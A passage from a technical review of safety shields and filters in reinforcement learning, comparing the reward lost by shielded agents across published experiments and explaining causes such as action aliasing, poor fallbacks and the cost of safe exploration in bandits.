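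When the probabilities are estimated from samples, the difference between the learned model and the real environment adds a further loss. The guarantee includes the expected time until the system either fails or becomes permanently safe. The paper's general formula for that time gives about 2 × 10²¹ steps for a model with 20 states and a smallest-probability term of 0.1. This number is so large that the guarantee is useful mainly as proof that the loss vanishes with unlimited data, although the loss was already small with limited data in the experiments described earlier.

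*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) works without the model. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest expected harm that can follow each action. If the agent's proposed mix of actions would exceed a budget for expected harm, the shield blends in just enough of the safest action to bring the estimate back within it. Expected harm may still exceed the budget by up to 2Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 permits an excess of 2.

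The optimality proof for this method covers only deterministic environments, and only in the limit where the critic's error goes to zero. The method can be suboptimal when chance is involved, as in the dispatcher example. After a random event, it allows each possible next state its estimated minimum harm plus an equal share of the remaining budget. Ignoring discounting, the robot therefore gets an allowance of 1% in both directions and can take either shortcut half the time. Its best gain is 3.5, although a policy that stays within the same harm limit could gain 5. The paper proposes that future versions learn where risk is most worth taking.

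## How much reward do shielded agents lose in experiments?

In most published comparisons, a shielded agent finishes training with about as much reward as an unshielded one, and often with more. Large losses occur mainly when the shield permits very few actions. These results probably underestimate the reward lost to shielding, because many of the unshielded agents learned their tasks badly and most of the tasks already penalize failure in the reward.

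### Balancing a pendulum and hovering a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated control tasks. In one, the agent applies torque to a pendulum to balance it upright. In the other, a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The reward in both tasks depends mainly on how close the system stays to its target, and the target is safe, so a perfect agent has little reason to violate the safety constraint.

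Five algorithms were trained on each task, with ten random seeds each. TD3, SAC and a continuous version of PPO can choose any value within a range, such as an amount of thrust. DQN and a discrete version of PPO choose from a fixed list of actions. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor. All the shields for a task used the same certified set, so differences in reward between shields come from how they intervene, not from the verifier.

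The experiment also varied what the agent learned from each intervention. The training data could include the action the agent proposed, the action the shield executed, or both. In another variant, the agent lost a small fixed amount of reward each time the shield intervened.

No shielded agent broke the rule in either task. The pendulum task was too easy to separate the methods. Over 30 test episodes, almost every agent, with or without a shield, scored around −0.1 (closer to zero is better). The two clear exceptions were PPO agents that used projection and learned from the executed action, which scored −0.52 and −1.14. Krasowski and colleagues advise against training PPO on executed actions, because the algorithm assumes its data come from its own current policy.

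The quadrotor produced larger differences. The four algorithms other than DQN scored an average of −0.19 with a shield that replaces unsafe actions with random certified ones and penalizes each intervention, and −0.69 without any shield. This looks like a large benefit from safety.

That average depends on three baselines that had hardly learned to hover. Without a shield, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94% to 96%. Too little training does not obviously explain these results, since TD3 converged faster than any other baseline.

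Discrete PPO gives a more useful comparison because its unshielded agent did learn. It scored −0.11 and broke no rules in testing. Replacement with a penalty also scored −0.11, and replacement without one scored −0.13. Replacement with the fallback controller scored −0.19 with a penalty and −0.34 without. Masking scored −0.25, and projection ranged from −0.24 to −0.44. The loss therefore ranged from zero to 0.33, although the rule, the certified set and the learning algorithm were the same throughout.

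The two tied agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.03 over 30 episodes, so the data are consistent with a true difference of about 0.04 in either direction.

The intervention penalty raised the average score, but its effect varied by algorithm. When actions were replaced with random certified ones, the penalty improved continuous PPO's score from −0.39 to −0.28, barely changed the scores of discrete PPO and SAC, and made TD3's slightly worse. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a constant penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or may fail there.

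### Driving to a goal and around a circle

Oh and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The agent is a small simulated car with two independently driven wheels. It senses its own motion and detects nearby objects with laser beams. The tasks are Goal, in which the car drives to a fixed spot among pillars, and Circle, in which it drives fast around a circle inside a wall.

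They tested two shields, both built on the same learned fallback policy. The rollout-based shield simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback after each proposed action, and permits the action if the car slows almost to a standstill without a violation. A stopped car stays safe, so passing this test amounts to a proof if the simulation is accurate. The value-based shield uses a neural network to judge whether the car is still safe, and it can't guarantee safety because the network can be wrong.

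The main baseline was SAC without a shield, with each episode ending at the first violation. The second baseline was constrained policy optimization (CPO), a soft-constraint method. Each method ran with five seeds, and the paper reports the returns as curves.

With the rollout-based shield, the car never broke the rule in either task. The value-based shield allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, returns under the two shields were nearly identical and matched unshielded SAC. On Circle, the car learned faster with the rollout-based shield and reached the higher return described earlier. With the value-based shield, its return ended at about the same level as with SAC.

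The equal returns on Goal are fairly convincing, because the SAC agents all reached a plateau and varied little between seeds. A safety rule blocks few useful actions in this task, because the car often starts with a clear route to its destination.

CPO, the soft-constraint method, did worse on both reward and safety. On Goal, it learned slowly and had the most violations of any method. On Circle, it had earned almost nothing after 150,000 steps, and even when trained to convergence it earned less than the car with the rollout-based shield. The comparison is not entirely even, because the appendix lists 64 neurons per layer for CPO and 256 for SAC, although the main text describes model capacity as identical across methods. Tuning also helped the value-based shield, since Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations.

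### Grid worlds and games

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shield-building tool in two grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. They trained PPO agents with and without shields and reported each result as a curve averaged over five runs.

In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tile. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Agents with shields set to a risk threshold of either 1% or 0.1% reached high rewards early in training with few falls. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

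In the other world, a patrolling adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary always makes the move that is worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent earned little and was still getting caught at the end of training. Since the shielded agent found a safe route to the goal, the gap between the two curves mostly reflects how badly PPO learned without the shield.

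Six other grid tasks show the same effect more directly. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and must, for example, avoid moving robots or collect rocks that may be dangerous. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. Shielded agents never broke it, and they usually learned faster. In a task called Avoid, the unshielded agent stayed in a corner out of the robots' reach and got a return of about −100, when the best possible was 991. But when the agent could see the whole grid, unshielded REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six tasks, so the shield's advantage came from making a hard learning problem easier.

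The shield made little difference in one of the six tasks, Evade, in which the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The shield seldom blocked a move, and when it did, the agent usually had another that was just as good. The blocked moves also carried only a very small chance of collision, so an unshielded agent rarely lost reward by taking them. If such an agent collided once in 1,000 episodes, preventing that collision would raise its average reward by about a thousandth, which is too little to detect in the ten test episodes that each evaluation used.

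In a task called Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, and its movements are uncertain. The shield sends the rover back to recharge before it can get stranded. This lowered reward when episodes were very short. The unshielded rover risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded rover ran out of time. The difference disappeared with longer episodes, because the shielded rover could then make several attempts.

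A two-player version of the game Snake allows a comparison in numbers. Each snake tries to eat its apples before the other does, or to make its opponent crash. The shield calculates the risk of collision over the next several steps and blocks moves that are too dangerous. One of the learning agents had a reward that encouraged it to cut off its opponent, a risky tactic. Experimenters trained it by deep Q-learning, with and without a shield, and then played 1,000 games with each version:

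- The agent trained and tested without a shield won 870 games.
- The agent trained and tested with a shield won 906.
- The agent trained without a shield but tested with one won 913.
- The agent trained with a shield but tested without one won 698.

The shield thus increased wins by about four percentage points, even when the experimenters added it only after training. The difference between 913 and 906 could easily be due to chance. In another version of the game, an agent whose shield blocked any action with more than a 1% risk earned slightly less reward than one with a much looser shield. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples that were slightly dangerous to reach, which gave its opponent time to eat its own apples.

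### Where shields cost a lot

The clearest large loss comes from a problem with several robots. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies robots that must each reach a target on a small grid without two of them entering the same square. The robots cannot communicate and each sees only nearby squares, so each must choose a move without knowing what the others will do.

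The experiments compared a conservative shield, which often forces robots to stay where they are, with a permissive one, which makes better use of what the robots observe and so can allow more moves. In the first test, the robots chose at random among the available moves, to measure how much freedom each shield leaves without any influence from learning.

On a 4 × 4 grid with two robots that could see two squares away, both robots reached their targets in 27% of unshielded runs and collided in the other 73%. The permissive and conservative shields both prevented all collisions. The robots succeeded in 93% of runs under the permissive shield but only 5% under the conservative one, a lower success rate than with no shield.

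Yang and Yoshida also trained robots on a 3 × 3 grid using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Under the conservative shield, trained robots did only slightly better than random ones. Robots with the permissive shield had the best success rates, whether they had trained with it or received it afterwards.

When three robots on the 4 × 4 grid could see only one square away, success under the permissive shield fell to 26%, compared with 3% for unshielded random robots. In 41% of runs, the shield reached a point where it had no certified action. A report of "zero collisions" can therefore include many runs in which the shield ran out of certified actions.

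A walking robot can also obey a safety rule without completing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that must jump a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay upright, with 1,000 simulated episodes for each filter. With a filter designed only to avoid failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. With one that also aimed for the far side, it often got across but was liable to fall on landing or soon after. The most successful filter checked that the robot could cross, land and remain safe. That filter's specification included part of the task as well as the safety rule, so the comparison shows how little a safety rule alone helps with a difficult task.

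Some stricter filters reduce reward less. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested filters on a simulated 3D quadrotor. When the quadrotor had to track a moving reference, adding yaw and pitch constraints cut the number of steps with violations by about a third and lowered return by 13 points. In a simpler stabilization task, yaw constraints made no difference for agents trained with SAC. Because the comparison is between two filters, and the stricter one still allowed violations, these results do not show how much reward an agent would lose under a full safety guarantee.

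*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that applies probabilistic shields to automated valet parking, describes its work as the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in a realistic driving simulator.

In power grids, a shield may raise operating costs that the agent's return doesn't include. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates the load that a proposed action would put on each power line. If a line would exceed its limit, the shield searches a small set of remedies, such as disconnecting a line or changing generator output, and picks the one that alters the fewest controls. Changing generator output can be expensive for a real operator, but the return reflects that expense only if the designer includes it in the reward.

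### The comparisons side by side

The table covers the experiments with an unshielded baseline. "Curve" means that the result comes from a graph or a description of one.

| Task | Unshielded baseline | Runs | Return or success: shielded vs unshielded | Violations: shielded vs unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Five algorithms | 10 seeds each | Mostly around −0.1 vs around −0.1 | 0 vs 0 after training |
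| Quadrotor | Discrete PPO | 10 seeds | −0.11 to −0.44 vs −0.11 | 0 vs 0 after training |
| Quadrotor, replacement or projection | Continuous PPO, TD3, SAC | 10 seeds each | −0.15 to −0.44 vs −0.86 to −0.90 | 0 vs 94–96% |
| Goal, rollout-based shield | SAC | 5 seeds | Curve: equal | 0 vs some |
| Circle, rollout-based shield | SAC | 5 seeds | Curve: shielded higher | 0 vs some |
| Slippery cliff | PPO | 5 runs | Curve: shielded high early, unshielded reasonable | Few vs continuing |
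| Patrolling adversary | PPO | 5 runs | Curve: shielded much higher | Persistent avoidance vs repeated capture |
| Six partly visible grids | REINFORCE | 10 test episodes per evaluation | Curve: shielded usually higher, little difference in Evade | 0 vs 3,153 in 5,000 training episodes |
| Snake | Deep Q-learning | 1,000 test games | 906 vs 870 wins | 0 vs at most 130 games |
| Two robots, conservative shield | Random moves | Random 4 × 4 grids | 5% vs 27% | 0 vs 73% |
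| Two robots, permissive shield | Random moves | Random 4 × 4 grids | 93% vs 27% | 0 vs 73% |

The most informative rows are those in which the baseline learned the task and the shield left the agent plenty of freedom. They include the pendulum, Goal, Snake and the best shielded version of discrete PPO on the quadrotor. In these cases, the shielded agent did about as well as the unshielded one or slightly better. Engineers can reasonably expect a similarly small loss on another small, well-modelled task if they choose a suitable way for the shield to intervene. The discrete PPO results show how much reward an agent can lose when they choose poorly.

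Many of the larger gains from shielding are due more to a weak baseline than to the shield. They appear where the unshielded agent barely hovered, hid in a corner or never learned to escape its pursuer. As with the delivery robot, these gains may disappear with a better learning algorithm.

The experiments are also poorly suited to measuring specification cost, because their tasks usually penalize failure, which makes that cost smaller. The agent loses 1 point of reward for falling into lava and 100 for losing at Snake, and in the driving tasks a violation ends the unshielded SAC agent's episode. Refuel with short episodes is unusual because a risky policy can earn more reward than a safe one, and the shield reduced reward there. Commercial tasks may be more like Refuel than like the other tasks if unsafe shortcuts save time and rarely lead to an accident.

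Modest losses are hard to detect with few runs. With five runs per method, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two average returns is about plus or minus 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. A shield that lowered the return by one standard deviation would therefore often show no statistically significant loss. This matters less for the driving experiments, where runs varied little, than for noisier tasks.

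Publication bias probably makes the losses look even smaller. Most of these papers introduce a shield, a tool for building shields or a theorem in favour of them, and researchers have little reason to publish a new design that halves the reward. The largest losses in the set come from designs included for comparison with a better one, such as the conservative shield for the grid robots and the filter that rarely let the four-legged robot jump. Researchers may choose especially weak designs for these comparisons, so the results may overstate the loss from a typical conservative shield.

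## Why do some shielded agents lose more than others?

The quadrotor results of Krasowski and colleagues showed that the loss can depend on what a shield does with a rejected action and on what the agent learns from the rejection. Designers control both, so they can avoid much of this kind of loss.

### When many proposals have the same result

The verifier requires the car that is 60 metres from the level crossing to slow by at least 1.9 metres per second squared. Under projection, proposals to slow by 1, hold speed or accelerate all result in braking at 1.9. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The agent gets the same next state and the same reward each time, so it can't tell which proposal was closest to acceptable.

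That is a problem for algorithms that learn by following a slope. In these, a neural network called a critic estimates the return that follows each action, and training shifts the policy in whichever direction the estimate rises. Suppose the best deceleration is 2.5 and a deceleration of u is worth −(u − 2.5)². The agent currently proposes 0, so the shield executes 1.9, which is worth −0.36. Engineers can place the shield in either of two positions:

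- **In the environment.** The critic scores the proposal. Every proposal below 1.9 is worth −0.36, so an accurate critic is flat there and its slope at 0 is zero.
- **In the policy.** The projection becomes the policy's last layer, and the critic scores the executed action. Its slope at 1.9 is 1.2, which correctly favours harder braking. But the algorithm must multiply this by how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes, which is zero.

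Either way, the agent stays at 0 and keeps losing 0.36, even though the shield allows 2.5. When an action has several components, only the part of the slope perpendicular to the edge of the certified set disappears, so the agent can still learn to move along the edge.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both positions, so any difference between them comes from learning. They expected the policy position to do worse, because a real critic is never perfectly accurate and usually keeps some slope where the projection's slope is exactly zero. For algorithms such as A2C, whose critic scores states instead of actions, they prove that the two positions give identical training updates.

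The usual remedy is to subtract w(u − u′)² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, u′ is the executed action and w is a weight. At a proposal of 0, this adds a slope of 3.8w towards harder braking. The slope shrinks as the proposal nears 1.9, but random exploration can push the proposal past 1.9, where the ordinary reward guides learning. When the shield is part of the policy, the penalty goes into the policy's training objective rather than the reward.

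The table gives average returns over seven training runs per setting for TD3, an algorithm that follows the critic's slope directly. The penalty columns show the best result among the penalty weights tried.

| Task | Shield in environment | With penalty | Shield in policy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
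| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Heating and battery control | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, agents trained with the shield in the policy did far worse on three of the four tasks. Penalties closed nearly all of that gap on the quadrotor and put these agents ahead on the other two. But the last column has an advantage because it takes the best of eight variants (two kinds of penalty at four weights), while the second takes the best of four. Returns also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the navigation task. Training with the shield in the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

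Penalties can also make performance worse. On the pendulum, with the shield in the environment, the heaviest penalty lowered TD3's return from −11.5 to −45.5. A2C's return on the same task improved from −177 to −25 with the best weight, but only to −156 with the heaviest. On the navigation task, every weight made A2C worse, and the heaviest increased interventions from 57 to 100 per episode. The best route there passes close to the obstacles, so the penalty discourages the agent from taking it.

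A fixed penalty for each intervention is even harder to set. It is the same for every proposal below 1.9, so the critic's estimates stay flat across that range. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried several penalties on a Safety Gym task. A penalty of 0.01 did not affect how often the shield intervened, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to avoid the shield but made it worse at the task. A fixed penalty can still work when its size suits the task, as it did on average for Krasowski and colleagues.

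Aliasing, in which the filter maps many actions to the same one, can stop an agent from learning at all. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, 4 of 10 agents never learned to balance a pole on a cart. They scored between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates differed by less than 0.001 across the whole range. Adding a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction, with a weight of 0.3, raised all four scores to at least 134. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partially.

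### When the agent keeps pushing against its shield

An agent trained without a shield may keep proposing actions that the shield forbids, as the delivery robot did at the ledge. On a physical machine, this chattering makes movement jerky near the safety limit.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the loss on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without leaving the permitted area. Agents trained without a shield averaged 222.1 out of a maximum return of 250 when they flew without one, and 200.2 when they flew with one. Agents trained with the shield, a penalty on corrections and safe starting positions averaged 214.1. Training this way recovered about 14 of the 22 points lost, and the drone's commands changed less than half as sharply.

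However, much of that gain did not require a shield during training. Learning where the limits were helped most, and agents could also learn this from a penalty. Agents that trained without a shield but lost 0.1 points of reward for each violation averaged 210.3 once they had the shield. On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, shielded training raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, while a simple violation penalty raised it to 311.7.

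The clearer advantage of shielded training is safety while learning. In the simulation, 0.22% of training steps broke a constraint with the shield on, compared with at least 67% without it. Shielded agents also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so they needed about twice as much computing time.

An agent can come to depend on its shield. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the shield, the agents that had averaged a return of 214.1 dropped to 31.2. A heavier penalty on corrections prevented this drop, but every agent broke constraints without the shield. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use both a filter and a safety reward in training so that a humanoid robot can avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the filter. This saves computation on the robot but gives up the safety guarantee at deployment,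 because nothing checks its actions.

Later work mostly keeps the shield on during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on, and the agent learned faster than one without a filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger it. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a filter but adds no safety term to the task reward. This avoids having to choose a penalty weight but loses the gradient that a correction penalty would provide. FAITH's deployed filter is a learned approximation and has no safety guarantee.

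Adding a shield after training can be harmless if the trained policy seldom comes near the safety limits. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* added filters to agents that had trained without any safety signal. Among the policies that then passed a statistical safety test, average return fell from 138 to 133 on the cart-and-pole tasks and stayed at 219 on the quadrotor tasks.

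### When the fallback ignores the task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced model predictive shielding, a widely used form of the fallback check described earlier. A proposed action passes if it leads to a recoverable state, from which the fallback can bring the system to a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps. Because the shield checks states only as they come up, it works for systems too complex for engineers to compute the safe set in advance.

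The fallback is usually something like "stop", even when the robot could have steered round the obstacle. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the resulting loss as recovery regret:

E[ I(s) × (V(s) − Q(s, fallback)) ].

Here I(s) is 1 if the shield intervenes in state s and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the best return available from s, and Q(s, fallback) is the return from one fallback step followed by the best possible behaviour. The average is over the states the agent visits. The delivery robot loses a point per step, so it loses 1 point if it stops needlessly in front of a crate. If it keeps driving at the crate and the shield stops it 40 times, it loses 40 points. A poor fallback therefore reduces the return most for an agent that keeps triggering it.

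The dynamic version replaces the fixed response with a short search. When a proposal fails the check, a planner looks for a sequence of actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + ⋯ + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where n is the planning horizon and Q is the agent's own estimate of the return beyond it. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the original fallback. The shield executes the first action of the best plan, or uses the fallback if the search finds none. The agent also trains on the planner's actions, so it learns ways round an obstacle that plain stopping would never show it.

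Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the horizon. Their experiments used n = 5. If γ is 0.99, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so the theorem does little to explain gains at that horizon, which depend more on how good the estimate Q is.

The planner's gains were large where the shield intervened often. In the hardest task, a robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls to reach a goal. When the robot could accelerate in any direction, it averaged −0.9 with the plain fallback and 13.0 with the planner, and interventions fell from 240 to 24 per episode. With the plain fallback, the shield kept pushing the robot back from the first opening, and by the end of training the robot could not get past it in most runs. A two-wheeled robot improved from 8.5 to 13.0 on the same task. With a single wall, interventions were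 rare and the planner and plain fallback did equally well.

Some differences in these results don't come from the planner. On a task with a fixed obstacle, the dynamic version scored 32.7 and the plain version 8.6, although neither shield intervened in the reported episodes. The plain version's scores had a standard deviation of 48 over five seeds, so one or two failed runs may account for the gap. On a hill-climbing task, the plain version scored slightly higher, at 85.1 against 81.2.

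The planner needs an exact, deterministic model. It took an average of 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened, and the car approaching the level crossing would travel 8 metres in that time. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python code on one processor core, so a faster implementation would reduce the delay.

Other work relaxes the need for an exact model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extended the basic design to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the model from data and accepts states from which the fallback succeeds with high probability. The risks accepted at each step can't add up to more than the total permitted risk, so a 1% limit over 1,000 steps allows an average of 0.001% per step. Checking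 every step also takes up most of the training time. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter first searches for a certified action close to the one the agent proposed and uses the fallback only if it finds none.

### When the shield steps in late

In many robots, one decision by the agent lasts for several control steps, and the shield checks each step. It lets the action continue as long as the robot could take one more step and then stop safely. Frequent checks make the shield more permissive, because it can delay intervening while it tracks how a nearby person or obstacle moves. But when it does intervene, the action is already under way, so the robot makes an emergency stop.

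Thumm and colleagues add a check before the action begins. It simulates the whole action followed by a stop, and changes the action if a collision is possible. Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection searches for the farthest point towards the intended position that the robot can reach without a possible collision. The original shield stays on and provides the safety guarantee.

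Both methods were tested on four Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds each. Projection greatly reduced interventions on all four, but its return was slightly lower than the ordinary shield's. The lower return makes sense because the longer check must allow for everything an obstacle might do during the whole action, so it rejects some actions that would have been harmless. Replacement helped less because random sampling often failed to find an action that passed.

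In a second experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. The ordinary shield intervened in 2.5% of steps, or ten times in a full 400-step episode. Either proactive method cut this to about 0.25%, or about once per episode. Return stayed the same with replacement and fell slightly with projection, so the benefit is smoother movement and less strain on the hardware, which count towards the return only if the designer rewards them.

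A shield that looks too few steps ahead can also fail to keep the agent safe. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* tested a one-step filter on a robot running down a corridor. To avoid a wall, the robot must first turn and then push away, so by the time the filter detected the danger, no single action could prevent it. The robot left the corridor in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for an agent trained with a violation budget but no filter. Enlarging the safety margin did not help.

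### What better training cannot recover

The fallback determines which actions a shield certifies, and neither training nor planning a better recovery adds to them. Banerjee and colleagues' planner improves what a robot does after a rejection, but the shield still uses the original fallback to check proposals. If that fallback can only brake in a straight line, the shield rejects any action that leaves too little room to stop, even when there is plenty of room to swerve. Recovering the performance lost to these rejections requires a fallback that can swerve.

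Two simulated running robots with a speed limit give a rough idea of how much the loss of reward depends on training. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* added a filter to already trained policies and adjusted its safety margin until tests showed, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of episodes would break the limit. This guarantee is statistical, not a proof. Agents trained without regard to the limit earned an average reward of 7,267 without the filter and 543 with it. Agents trained with a penalty for speeding earned 2,720 without the filter and 2,337 with it.

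The first group lost about 6,700 points. Better training could have recovered about 1,800 of them, the difference between 543 and 2,337. The filter accounts for about 400, the amount it took from agents that already respected the limit. The remaining 4,500 or so are mostly specification cost, because the robots earn reward for running fast and the rule forbids it. The split is approximate because a better algorithm might earn more than 2,720 within the limit.

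Agents trained with the filter on did worse than the penalized ones, averaging about 1,100 after the same test. They had earned about 2,600 with their training margin, but that margin left too many episodes unsafe, and widening it removed most of the return. To get the full benefit of shielded training, engineers need to settle the margin first or retrain the agent after changing it.

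## What does it cost to explore safely when the dangers are unknown?

The shields described so far start with a model that covers every danger, even if some of its probabilities are rough. Many agents have no such model and must learn from experience which actions are safe, without ever taking an unsafe one. Such an agent gives up reward while it gathers evidence inside a small region that it already trusts. It may also lose some reward permanently if it can never gather enough evidence to show that a better region is safe.

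### Why the agent needs a safe place to start

Suppose a robot faces two unmarked doors, with a pit behind one of them. If it knows nothing else and has to choose, it falls half the time, and no algorithm can improve on that.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prove a lower bound on safety violations when the dangers are unknown. Their agent moves among S states, each with an unknown danger level and all subject to the same known limit. On each visit it gets a noisy reading of the danger level, and the violation is the amount by which the true level exceeds the limit. If an algorithm's regret on every problem is at most a twenty-fourth of the largest possible total reward, then on some problem its total violation over T steps must be of order √(ST). With 100 states and a million steps, that is about 10,000, ignoring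 constants.

A rough calculation gives the same scale. If a state exceeds the limit by a small gap g, the agent needs about 1/g² noisy readings to notice, and each reading adds g to the total violation. The violation is therefore about 1/g per state, or S/g across S states. With 100 states, a million steps allow 10,000 readings of each, so the smallest detectable gap is about 0.01 and S/g is again 10,000.

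The algorithm that matches this bound treats every untried action as safe until experience shows otherwise, which is the opposite of what a shield does. If all the unsafe states exceed the limit by a clear margin, the algorithm's total violation eventually stops growing. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) also prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* that violations are unavoidable without a known safe action, and they recommend trying suspicious actions early so that fewer violations occur later. That may suit a system whose mistakes do little harm, but a robot near a pit needs an action, a policy or a set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe.

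### Growing a safe set from a seed

The simplest setting for studying safe exploration is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward, and its choice has no effect on later rounds. Suppose a pump's pressure rises in proportion to its dial setting, at an unknown rate of at most 2 bar per notch, and the pipe can hold 10 bar. Settings up to 5 are safe whatever the rate. If the true rate is 1, settings up to 10 are also safe, but the controller has no data yet to show this. It therefore runs the pump at 5 or below and uses noisy pressure readings to narrow down the rate. Once it can rule out rates above 1.25, it may use settings up to 8.

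Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, analyse the general version. An action is a vector x, its average loss is μᵀx for an unknown vector μ, and every action must satisfy

μᵀBx ≤ c,

where the agent knows B and c. It also knows that μ has length at most R, so every action for which Bx has length at most c/R is certain to be safe. These actions form the seed. The algorithm picks at random from the seed for T₀ rounds. After that, it keeps a set of all the vectors that are still plausible given the data, and allows only actions that obey the rule for every one of them. Among those, it picks the action with the lowest loss under the most favourable plausible vector. It is therefore pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. The guarantee is statistical: with a probability that the designer chooses, no action ever breaks the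 rule.

The cost depends on the safety gap, which is the room to spare at the best safe action x*:

Δ = c − μᵀBx*.

Suppose more flow is always better and the pump's dial stops at 7. The best setting is then 7, which leaves 3 bar to spare. The controller can certify this setting once it rules out rates above about 1.43, and after that the safety rule no longer reduces performance. If the agent knows Δ in advance, the number of seed rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of T (and with 1/Δ²), and its regret grows roughly as √T, the same as without a safety rule.

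If the dial goes up to 20, the best safe setting is 10, exactly at the limit. Any remaining uncertainty about the rate keeps the controller slightly below 10, so it loses a little in every round. More seed rounds reduce the uncertainty, but they also add losses. T₀ seed rounds lose about T₀ in total and leave a loss of about 1/√T₀ in each later round. With a million rounds, the two losses balance at T₀ = 10,000, where the seed rounds lose about 10,000 and the remaining rounds lose about 0.01 each, also about 10,000 in total. In general, this gives regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T in the easier case, or 10,000 compared with 1,000 for a million rounds. The weaker bound also applies when the agent doesn't know the gap. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates the gap as it runs. It did better in simulation, but they prove no better bound for it.

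In this linear setting, if the best safe action satisfies the safety rule with room to spare, it would still be the best action without the rule. The √T bound is therefore less useful than it sounds, because it covers only problems in which the specification cost is zero. The T^(2/3) bound applies when the rule excludes a better action.

Amani and colleagues left open whether T^(2/3) could be improved, and later work reached the square-root rate in closely related problems. Wei and colleagues list two algorithms for multi-step problems with a limit at every step, and the regret of both grows as the square root of the number of episodes. One needs a known safe action in every state, and the other a known network of safe transitions. Both also assume star-convex sets, meaning the straight line from a central point to any other point in the set stays inside it. An agent at a known safe action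 can then move towards a better one in small steps. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) proves upper and lower regret bounds for a linear bandit with a limit on every round. The 2019 problem differs slightly because the agent never observes how close it came to the limit and has to infer this from its losses.

### When the agent can save up for its experiments

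A company may care less about any single experiment than about its total revenue over time. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a firm that wants to test alternatives to a website that earns a steady income. The firm's revenue to date must never fall more than 10% below what the old site would have earned. In general, the total reward must always stay above a fraction 1 − α of the total from a default action.

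Each round on the default action, with average reward μ₀, adds αμ₀ to a reserve. The algorithm experiments whenever a pessimistic estimate shows that the reserve will stay above zero, and otherwise returns to the default. Leaving out logarithms, its regret over T rounds with n alternatives is of order

√(nT) + n/(αμ₀).

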